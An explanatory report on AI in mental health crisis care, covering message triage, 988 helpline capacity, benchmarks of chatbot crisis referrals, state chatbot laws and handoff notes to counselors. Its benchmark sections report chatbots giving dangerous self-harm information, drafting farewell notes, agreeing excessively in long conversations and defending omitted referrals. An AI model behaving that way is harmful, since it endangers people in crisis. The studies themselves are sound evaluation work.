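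The researchers tested the system live in October 2022 on 102,471 patient messages, of which about 0.5 percent were crises. They report a sensitivity of 97.5 percent and a positive predictive value of 66 percent. Their main specificity figure, 97.0 percent, covers only the messages that passed the filter. Daily specificity across all messages was between 99.4 and 99.9 percent. These results imply roughly 780 flags in the month, so specialists had to check about 25 of the roughly 3,300 messages that arrived each day.

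The true sensitivity is probably lower, because the researchers counted a miss only if staff came across the message in their ordinary work and reported it. They presumed every other unflagged message was harmless. Their counts of crisis messages that the filter stopped also conflict, with four in the analysis of failures and 28 in a table of message characteristics. If 28 is right, the whole system's sensitivity was about 93 percent.

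The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review was between 8 and 13 minutes. According to an internal analysis, responses took "over 9 h on average" before the system went live. A news account from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, rounds this to a fall from 10 hours to under 10 minutes. Both versions compare an average with a median, and a few messages left overnight can greatly raise an average. The study also had no control group, and it measured time only until the specialist marked the flag, which may be some time before the patient heard from anyone. The improvement is hard to estimate but was probably large, because urgent messages had previously been mixed in with requests to reschedule.

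Nearly all of the remaining wait came from the software. A flag took 8 to 11 minutes to appear on Slack, and a specialist then typically dealt with it within a minute. Specialists could respond that quickly only because they had time to spare. At a helpline where every counselor is already in a conversation, a flag would wait until one of them finished.

The detector might also be much less precise at a helpline, where people probably write more like patients close to a crisis than like someone asking about a prescription. In an earlier test on 481 messages, many of them sent in the week before a recorded crisis, it flagged 88 percent of the non-crisis messages.

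### When an AI answers first

Reordering a queue doesn't reduce counselors' workload, but an AI that talks to callers first could. *When AI Listens First* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of a helpline where every caller starts with a generative AI, which assesses risk, offers emotional support and may escalate the call to a counselor. In the model, callers can hang up while they wait.

In this model, more accurate triage or more supportive conversation from an AI can fail to improve a helpline's overall results once congestion and hang-ups are taken into account. One plausible reason is that a comforting AI keeps people on the line who would otherwise have left, and they join the queue for a counselor. By the arithmetic above, 6 percent more contacts would double the wait at a line that is already 90 percent busy. Keeping those callers may still be right, but the helpline then needs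 more counselors.

The study also finds that, under what it calls mild conditions, designers should put all the AI's effort into either triage or emotional support. The choice depends on which works better and how much each helps the other. New Zealand's Welcome service does some of both. Since it is meant to pass everyone to a person, it can reduce the counselors' workload only by shortening their conversations. If it also persuades more people to stay, the queue could grow.

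The model is deliberately simplified and uses no data from a working helpline, so it can't be used to predict what will happen at any particular service. It implies that a helpline must measure how quickly its callers give up, and how many of them an AI could help without a counselor, before it can predict whether the AI will shorten the wait.

### How long people wait now

In 2020, the predecessor of the 988 crisis line answered only about 30 percent of chats and 56 percent of texts, according to figures Swaminathan and colleagues cite. The federal government has since awarded states more than $500 million to build up their call centers, including hiring and training staff. The Government Accountability Office found in *Suicide Prevention* (2026) that from July 2022 to September 2025, the monthly answer rate never fell below about 70 percent for chats or 82 percent for texts. The rate for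 calls rose from 83 to 90 percent.

The 988 Lifeline received 460,264 calls in September 2025, and about ten percent of them, or 46,000, ended before a counselor picked up. Some of those callers had changed their minds or lost the connection, and the data don't distinguish them from people who gave up waiting.

Calls took 31 to 39 seconds to answer on average, depending on the month. The average for texts ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, and for chats from 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes. Federal officials told GAO that written conversations last longer and that some states do not staff text and chat around the clock. They attributed the slower replies in June and July 2024 to a surge in volume.

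A local center generally has two minutes to answer a call, and five for a text or chat, before the system passes the contact to a national backup center. Backup counselors know less about services near the caller. They also work only in English, so a Spanish-language contact stays in its own queue however long the wait.

In September 2025, state answer rates for calls ranged from 57 to 100 percent, a spread that national averages don't show. The figures also depend on how states count abandoned calls. KFF Health News reports that Georgia changed its count to include only calls that disconnected after more than 30 seconds on hold and to exclude calls rerouted to backup centers.

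The Veterans Crisis Line, staffed by Department of Veterans Affairs employees, is faster. In the 2025 fiscal year it answered calls in 8.6 seconds and texts in 27.1 seconds on average, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

### Who pays for the counselors

Demand for 988 is growing faster than federal funding. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports that contacts rose 23 percent in fiscal 2025, and KFF reports that by March 2026 they were nearly 50 percent higher than two years earlier. The government has asked Congress to keep funding at $534.6 million for fiscal 2027, when it expects 11 million contacts, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $49 in federal funding per contact.

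States were supposed to take over 988 funding eventually, but few have a lasting way to do so, according to KBIA's *988 suicide hotline is getting more calls than ever* (2026). Twelve states charge a 988 fee on phone bills. Two of them, Illinois and Minnesota, answered 90 percent of their calls in-state in July 2026, compared with 81 percent in Wisconsin, which has no fee, according to WXPR's *Despite bipartisan support, 988 Crisis Lifeline faces funding shortage* (2026). Three states are too few to show that the fee caused the difference.

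Call center managers say that money is the main obstacle. For *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed the leaders of 159 of the network's 206 centers. Eighty-nine percent of these leaders had difficulty getting the resources to hire. Recruitment was a problem for 86 percent of centers with only paid staff, compared with 66 percent of those that also used volunteers.

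A service can also close while people are still using it. 988's specialized service for LGBTQ+ young people received 69,571 contacts in June 2025, and the Trump administration closed it the following month. In October 2026 the health department was restoring it under pressure from Congress, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026).

A California line that offers peer support before problems become emergencies was about to lose 80 percent of its state funding in August 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* reports that its operator planned to lay off 200 of 250 staff and expected to answer only a fifth of about 30,000 monthly calls. Alex, a 15-year-old who used the line, had already noticed slower and less personal replies. When friends were asleep and the line was no help, Alex turned to ChatGPT,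 telling the newspaper that it "feels silly, but it's better than nothing."

Some states are using fines on AI companies whose chatbots fail to refer people in crisis to help as a new source of money for 988, according to WXPR. If the fines get companies to make these referrals, more people will contact 988, but the fines will bring in less money to pay the counselors who answer them.

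## Whether chatbots direct people in crisis to human help

A state that fines AI companies for failing to refer people in crisis to human help assumes that chatbots can make these referrals and sometimes don't. Recent tests support both assumptions. The leading general chatbots usually suggest human help when someone says plainly that they are suicidal, but they are less reliable when the signs of danger are indirect or build up slowly. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, do much worse.

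### After a chatbot detects danger

A company can respond to signs of a crisis in several ways, and most large companies combine them. It can train the model to answer warmly, withhold information about methods of suicide and suggest a hotline. The model writes a new reply each time, so the suggestion may be specific, vague or missing. The company can also move the conversation to a more careful model, as OpenAI began to do in September 2025. It can display a banner with a hotline number next to the reply. The banner looks the same every time, but it appears only if a detector triggers it. The company can also train the model to decline to answer or use a filter to block the reply.

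None of these brings a person into the conversation. OpenAI can also alert a parent or a chosen contact in some cases, but a warm transfer would require a crisis service that had agreed to accept such transfers.

Test results depend on which of these responses the researchers could see. Many researchers send messages to a model through the interface for software developers, where they see the trained response but not the banner that a consumer app might add. Their figures can therefore understate how often users see a hotline number. Researchers who test the app itself see both, but they may not know which part of the system failed.

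### What the 35 percent in DistressBench means

*Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* (UA.News, October 2026) reported that chatbots recognized distress but offered no useful resources in about 35 percent of test dialogues. It drew on Nix's (2026) TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, whose summary says that chatbots spot distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Both articles describe the finding more broadly than the underlying study did.

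Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, a clinician also settled on a list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. An AI drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The score is then

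weight of the criteria the reply met / weight of all the criteria

If a list has criteria weighted 20, 10 and 5, a reply that misses only the 10-point criterion scores 25/35, or 71 percent. The median model also scored 71 percent. Scores ranged from 41 percent for Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick to 88 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

The 35.3 percent figure is based only on conversations in which a model met all the criteria for recognizing the crisis. It is the share of those conversations in which the model's final reply missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service or suggesting a particular safety step. A reply could therefore mention 988 and still count as a failure.

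Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5 percent offered some route to human help, and 77 percent named a crisis line or an emergency service. Only 5.5 percent offered no route, which, applied to the 35.3 percent failure rate, is about 2 percent of the crises that the models recognized. In 18 percent of the failures, or about 6 percent of recognized crises, the final reply offered no route. An earlier reply sometimes had, but someone in acute distress may not scroll back to find it.

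These percentages exclude conversations where the model did not clearly recognize the crisis. The published counts imply that models met every recognition criterion in about 68 percent of the conversations where the measure applied. In the rest, some replies missed the crisis, and others may have responded to it without naming it. The clinicians disagreed about whether a reply had to name the distress.

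The models did best at avoiding harm and worst at taking action:

| What clinicians looked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizes the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offers suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

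The last row deserves the least weight because the software that drafted the lists put a disclaimer criterion, such as saying that the chatbot is not a therapist, into every one. Clinicians also agreed only weakly about whether replies met it. De-escalation is a more serious weakness, since a reply can be kind and harmless without making the person any safer in the next hour.

A model that scores low may still be capable of the behavior. In a follow-up test of 22 models, the researchers paired a model's failed reply with one that met the missing criterion and asked the model which was better. In 85 percent of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could apply the criterion when shown it but did not judge a reply better for meeting it. When the missing criterion concerned resources, 39 percent of the models' written explanations defended the omission. Models chose the alternative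 reply more often when another AI had written it, so part of their preference was for style. The result suggests that developers could improve referrals by changing what they train models to prefer, though clinicians would first have to decide when the models' objections were right.

Replies also improved little as the danger became more urgent, scoring 70 percent when the user was planning self-harm and 72 percent when the user was acting on a plan. One model's filter returned an empty reply in 34.2 percent of conversations with an escalation pattern, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given those empty replies the highest score.

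The ranking of the models is less convincing than the pattern of failures. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. A simple adjustment for length moved that model from first to seventh. Someone in crisis also might not read a 747-word reply. Meta made the three highest-scoring models and bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the comparison.

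A panel of three AI models did the scoring. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another, so it seems adequate for scoring individual criteria. The total score is less closely linked to a clinician's overall opinion of a reply. The conversations were also simulated and assumed American crisis services, so the scores cannot measure how many people a chatbot helped.

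### A banner that appeared for the wrong patients

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Its crisis banner says "Help is available" and links to 988. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the banner with 14 descriptions of people having suicidal thoughts. They ran each description 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions, and in none of the 160 runs of the other ten.

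The banner did not appear more reliably when the danger was greater. Six of the descriptions involved active suicidal thoughts and a specific method, but only one of them triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method. Another patient, a 27-year-old, had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the description included only his symptoms and history, and in none when the researchers added normal test results, although normal blood tests do not make someone with suicidal thoughts any safer. The detector may have judged the message as a whole, so that the normal results outweighed the sentence about an overdose.

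Even weak evidence of danger justifies showing a banner, but in this test it failed to appear when the evidence was strong.

Even without the banner, the chatbot sometimes advised the user to seek help. In all 32 runs for the 27-year-old, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The study's physicians considered either that or an emergency department visit acceptable. But the appointment could be two days away, and the 988 link could have given him someone to talk to that night.

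An OpenAI spokesperson objected that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of users had access while OpenAI continued to improve the product. The first objection has some force against the study's wider results on medical emergencies, because the prompts required a single level of urgency. It has much less force against the missing banners, because a person who mentions a method of suicide should not have to send a second message to see a crisis line.

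### Companion chatbots and wrong numbers

Young people also turn to chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) compared 15 of these companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who was using drugs or alcohol. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

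General assistants recognized the teenager's need for more help in 27 of 30 conversations and gave a referral to a specific resource in 22. Companions recognized the need in 18 of 45 and made a referral in only five, so even when they recognized the need, they often didn't direct the teenager to help. The rates were similar across the three scenarios. Three conversations per chatbot are too few to rank individual products, but the difference between the two groups is very large.

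*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companion chatbots may fail to direct people in crisis to human help because companies design them to keep users engaged and emotionally attached, which may conflict with the limits that a crisis response requires. The four researchers work at Crisis Text Line, which receives some of the people whom chatbots refer. Their review also describes Pichowicz and colleagues' test of 29 chatbots, including some built for mental health. Most offered emergency resources when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, but many could not give accurate information about them. A study that counts referrals may therefore count a hotline number as a success even if it doesn't work in the user's country.

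Referrals can also come too late. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* describes an earlier test in which only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to call in an emergency. Two of those three didn't give it until two messages after the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

### Indirect questions

In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND published a test of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from 2024. Clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide by risk, and the researchers put each question to each model 100 times. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review that covers the study, reports that all three models declined to answer the highest-risk questions. GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The models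 were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk.

When chatbots declined to answer questions about suicide, they generally advised the user to contact a friend, a professional or a hotline, according to The Independent's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*. ChatGPT consistently answered questions about which means of suicide were most often fatal. Gemini sometimes refused to give even basic statistics.

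The study recorded whether a model answered but did not rate the answers. That is enough for a request for instructions, which a model should refuse. But the medium-risk questions also included a user who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. A direct answer could be excellent or terrible, and a refusal could leave the user with nobody to talk to. The results show that the models did not distinguish well between levels of risk, but they do not show how often users got suitable help.

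In *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 evaluation in JMIR Mental Health, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to each of five models three times. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5. The share of replies that scored 1 ranged from 0.26 percent for GPT-5 nano to 2.79 percent for Grok 4 Fast.

These averages look reassuring partly because 60 percent of the messages did not describe a crisis. When messages were about self-harm, 17.5 percent of Grok 4 Fast's replies and 4.8 percent of Llama 4 Scout's were harmful. Some replies from both models gave dangerous information after a warning or a suggestion to contact a professional, so a study that checked only for referrals would have counted them as acceptable.

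All five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information. When one user asked whether it was possible to hurt oneself without feeling pain, GPT-4o mini listed physiological explanations and then recommended medical attention for any injury, but did not ask why the user wanted to know.

GPT-4o mini scored the replies and was also one of the models tested, but there is little sign that it favored its own replies, since it gave them the lowest average score. However, two human experts agreed with each other more closely than with GPT-4o mini. The models also received each message without any earlier conversation, which may have made some ambiguous messages harder to interpret than in ordinary use.

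Newer models have improved, at least when the danger is explicit. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a test of 77 AI model versions in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that current models almost never explicitly encouraged suicide, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT consistently pointed users in obvious crisis to friends, family or outside support. Chinese models, however, rarely directed users to human support.

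Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about the user's own death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A request for a farewell note may contain no statement of intent for a detector to find, but a human friend would probably ask what the note was for.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similar results from a test by Mpathic, a company that sells AI safety services. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

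### Long conversations and the Raine case

Most tests use only one message or a handful, but a troubled user may talk to the same chatbot for months. In November 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that used teen accounts where the companies offered them. The chatbots often gave suitable, scripted replies in short conversations, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones, according to Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*.

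Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one of Google's smaller models fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often excessive agreement with the user. Because the testers were looking for failures, this rate can't be used to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. But the conversations show that a model able to refuse a dangerous request in the first message can still be led into violations later.

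OpenAI had already conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations when it said, in October 2025, that an update to GPT-5 had made responses that fell short of its standards 65 to 80 percent less common across several areas of mental health. OpenAI wrote those standards with advice from clinicians and made the estimate itself. The estimate also doesn't show how many poor responses remain, since a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent of responses to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. At ChatGPT's scale, that difference would affect a great many people.

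Raine v. OpenAI is the best-known case about a long series of conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, filed it in August 2025 after his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

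Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and, in the same conversations, become the reason someone doesn't call it. Counting referrals would not reveal this, nor would any test that ended after the first good reply.

Lawsuits against OpenAI and Google were still under way in October 2026, UA.News reports. Both companies deny families' claims that their chatbots encouraged self-harm, according to Digital Trends.

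### Whom a standard referral protects

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that companies design some chatbots to limit their own liability at the expense of people in crisis. Such a chatbot will discuss how to feel less sad, but when the user mentions suicide, it gives a standard hotline message and ends the conversation, even though this is when the user most needs to talk.

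On this view, giving a hotline number can also do harm. The user may have had a bad experience with a crisis line or may not have been looking for one. A teenager telling someone about their distress for the first time may take a stock message as a rejection and not try again.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose modeling chatbots on "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to recognize a crisis, listen and connect people to help. The chatbot would ask directly about suicide and keep talking while it helped the user find an acceptable next step, such as a peer support group, an online counselor or help with housing. It could also help the user write a safety plan or practice a call to a crisis line. It would explain that trained people are more reliable than AI and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. The proposal applies to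 adults and older adolescents, because younger children need stricter protection.

Some evidence supports the complaint about stock messages. GPT-4o mini often replied to users in crisis with an apology and a statement that it couldn't provide the help they needed. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 percent of its replies to suicidal messages were only partly appropriate. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4 percent of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. They also cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line despite the chatbots' referrals, and some found the referral distressing.

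The claim about companies' motives is harder to establish, because a refusal looks the same whether a company fears a lawsuit or believes that its model would make things worse. Kaveladze and colleagues give a request for a painless way to die as one example of a question that chatbots refuse. A chatbot of any design, including theirs, should refuse to answer that, but they object when it doesn't keep talking afterward. That criticism fits some current models less well, because DistressBench found no general shift to refusal when users expressed explicit intent.

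Longer engagement can also be dangerous. In the Common Sense Media test, the models that kept talking got worse as the conversation went on. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots, asked to rate possible replies to suicidal patients, overrated those that sounded warm, even when experts judged them clinically inappropriate. A model with that bias may feel supportive to the user while steering the conversation badly. Companion chatbots already offer plenty of engagement, and they made the fewest referrals in Brewster's test.

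Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They warn that users may become too dependent on a chatbot that seems to understand them. They also describe a chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien. Switching abruptly to an authoritative helper would be jarring, but staying in character during a crisis intervention would be no better. They leave the solution to further design work with users and clinicians.

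Half of the paper's 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of its preparation, and Microsoft Research supported the work. The paper proposes legal protection for developers that follow approved crisis guidelines, which could reduce the liability of Microsoft, the maker of the Copilot chatbot. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a suicide prevention training company, so they have an interest in the training model that the paper recommends. The paper discloses these ties. It does not test its proposal, and the ties are a reason to want independent evidence for it.

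The two sides partly agree. The clinicians behind DistressBench wanted chatbots to de-escalate and to give specific resources, so they too would mark down a response that gave only a hotline number. A chatbot could give the number at once and keep talking while the user decides whether to call. It remains unknown whether continuing the conversation makes the user more likely to call or replaces the call. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users over time to test this.

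Bridges Sober Living, a treatment provider, surveyed 1,011 adults who had been through a mental health or substance use crisis. Of those who had used a chatbot during it, 34 percent said it had encouraged them to seek professional help, according to ConsumerAffairs' *41% of Gen Z turn to AI chatbots for support*. That is far below the referral rates of general assistants in most tests. However, the figure is only a rough guide, because the survey relied on memory and many of these users may not have mentioned a crisis to the chatbot.

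### What California and New York require

California and New York require some chatbots to refer users in crisis to human help. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

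Under the California law, an operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, it must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices it issued. People injured by a violation can sue.

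New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers AI companions that simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service such as 988. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which does not require an annual count like California's.

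Neither law requires a person to read the conversation, take it over or check that the user reached anyone. An automatic notice with a phone number can satisfy the referral duty, though DistressBench's clinicians would often have wanted more than that.

California's annual count will also be hard to interpret. A company could raise its total by lowering its threshold and showing the notice to people who don't need it. A low total could mean that few users were in danger or that the detector missed them. To find out how often the notice fails to appear, California would need to test the chatbots itself, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health.

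## What a structured handoff contains and whether people complete it

Even when a crisis notice appears, the person in crisis still has to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again to a stranger. In a structured handoff, the service does most of that work.

### The steps of a transfer

The chatbot first suggests bringing in a counselor and explains why. It then asks the person to agree to the transfer and to what the counselor will see. Next, the service has to find a counselor who is on duty, speaks the person's language and uses the same channel, since someone typing in a shared bedroom may be unable to talk on the phone. The chatbot sends that counselor a summary, and the counselor confirms having read it. The chatbot stays in the conversation until the counselor's first message arrives. Later, someone checks whether the person and the counselor really spoke and, if they didn't,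 tries again to connect them.

A handoff can fail at any of these seven steps. If each one worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 48 percent of handoffs would succeed. The order also matters, because a chatbot that promises a counselor before finding one may let down a person who has just agreed to talk.

A handoff that follows all these steps is a warm transfer. When one human helper transfers a person to another, the first can't take another call until the second answers. A chatbot can wait with thousands of people at once, so staying with one person barely limits its ability to help others. But counselors are still scarce, and a better transfer doesn't make more of them available.

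A cold referral skips nearly all the steps. It needs no arrangement between the two services, and the person keeps control over when to call and what to say, which some people will prefer. But the service that gave out the number doesn't learn whether the person called, whereas in a warm transfer it at least finds out when the transfer has failed.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospital staff hand over patients at every change of shift, and many use a fixed format so that they don't leave out anything important. In SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), the sender describes what is happening now, gives the relevant history, says what the problem seems to be and asks the recipient to act on it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes SBAR as the dominant format of its kind and cites evidence that routine use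 makes patients safer.

I-PASS has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans (instructions for what to do if things go wrong), and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points back and asks questions. SBAR has no such step, so a sender can complete all four of its headings without knowing whether the receiver has understood.

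Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS with doctors in training on the pediatric wards of nine hospitals, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014. They counted medical errors at each hospital before and after it adopted the program. Errors and preventable injuries fell, while the rate of injuries that staff could not have prevented barely changed. This suggests that the fall was not due to patients being less sick, which would probably have affected both kinds of injury. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that didn't adopt the program, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the fall. The hospitals also trained their staff and observed handoffs, so the fall can't be attributed to the format alone.

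A hospital patient is still in bed if the handoff goes badly. A person in crisis may have closed the chat.

### A sample note

Crisis work also needs a distinction that neither format requires, between what the person said and what the software inferred. This fictional note, from a chatbot to a crisis counselor, makes that distinction and borrows the contingency plan and the confirmation from I-PASS:

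| Part | Note sent at 11:42 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Urgency | High. Maya is in the chat now and expects a counselor. |
| Her words | "I can't do another night like this." "I keep going back to look at the tablets." |
| AI's inference | Possible suicidal thoughts, with means nearby. She may be alone, because she mentioned an empty apartment. |
| Unknown | Whether she has taken anything tonight (the chatbot asked and she changed the subject). Whether she intends to act (the chatbot did not ask). Her age and location. |
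| Agreed to share | Her first name, her phone number and this note. She declined to share the full conversation and does not want anyone to contact her family. |
| First action | Ask whether she has taken anything. |
| If the chat drops | Send one text message to her number. She has agreed to this. |
| Confirmation | Before taking over, the counselor restates the main concern and the first action. |

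The entry for unknowns matters most. A conventional summary might reduce it to "no overdose reported", which a busy counselor could easily take as reassurance. The opposite mistake would be to write that Maya "has a plan to overdose", which presents an inference as fact and could result in police going to her home. If the handoff includes Maya's own words, the counselor can check the inference in a few seconds.

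The counselor can also see from the consent entry what Maya thinks they know. If the counselor mentioned something she had chosen not to share, Maya might stop talking.

When a handoff note uses quotations, the AI still chooses which sentences to quote, so the note can mislead by leaving out an important one even if every word is accurate.

### Errors in notes written by AI

Vedadi and colleagues measured such errors in general medicine. They tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that asks patients about their symptoms but may not give them individual medical advice. A second program checks each reply for advice before the patient sees it. After the conversation, g-AMIE drafts a message to the patient and writes a "SOAP" note, with sections for the patient's account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnosis (assessment) and the next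 steps (plan). A physician reads and edits the note alongside the full transcript, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios by text three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. The notes sometimes included details the patient had not given or recorded the patient's details incorrectly. The researchers put the rate of these errors at 12.5 percent for g-AMIE, 21 percent for the physicians and 14.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

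g-AMIE's notes were about as reliable as the clinicians', but some of its errors could have done harm. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the absence of pain there as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A crisis note could go wrong in the same way if an AI missed a mention of a weapon and then rated the danger as low because the person seemed to have no means of causing harm.

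The AI can also fail to ask about important symptoms. Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important, and g-AMIE covered 64 percent of them on average, compared with 40 percent for the physicians and 52 percent for the other clinicians. A note should therefore list the questions that nobody asked, although not every omission is an error, since good clinicians would not be expected to ask about all ten symptoms.

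Independent raters preferred g-AMIE's notes for their readability, completeness and accuracy. The notes were also much longer, and the supervising physicians took slightly longer to review them, though a review still took about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Long notes are a more serious problem for a counselor with someone waiting in the chat than for a physician who reviews them later in the day.

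In interviews, the supervising physicians said the system gave them too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly, both of which a crisis counselor must be able to do.

The comparison with clinicians probably favors g-AMIE, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed its authors. Actors follow a script, whereas someone in crisis may contradict themselves or hide how much danger they are in, so these error rates can't be applied to crisis notes.

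### Whether the note reaches the right person

AMIE has also given clinicians notes about real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. Clinicians said this material was useful and helped them prepare for the visit.

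But the note did not always reach everyone who needed it. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript to the trainee but not to the senior physician who oversaw the final plan, because trainees worked with several senior physicians and nobody could predict which one would oversee the case.

In this clinic the gap probably mattered little, because the doctor in the room had the note and could relay it. The study excluded mental health complaints. In a crisis service, a counselor who hasn't read the note may ask Maya to start again when she is most likely to leave. A required confirmation, as in I-PASS, would catch the unread note.

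### Limbic Access in the NHS

Limbic Access is a commercial chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression in England. It collects the details a service needs for a referral, then asks whether the person wants to add clinical information. Those who agree describe their symptoms and fill in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and daily functioning. The answers go into the patient's record, where the clinician can read them before the assessment.

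The report to the clinician also gives a risk level, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*. If a patient indicates acute risk, such as an intention to die by suicide, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services (a cold referral) and sends the clinic a "crisis alert". The alert completes a handoff only if someone on duty has to respond to it.

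*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who used the chatbot with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by other routes, such as a phone call or a family doctor. Its authors include staff of Limbic, which sells the chatbot, and of Everyturn, which ran the services.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
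|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered | 58.0% | 27.4% |

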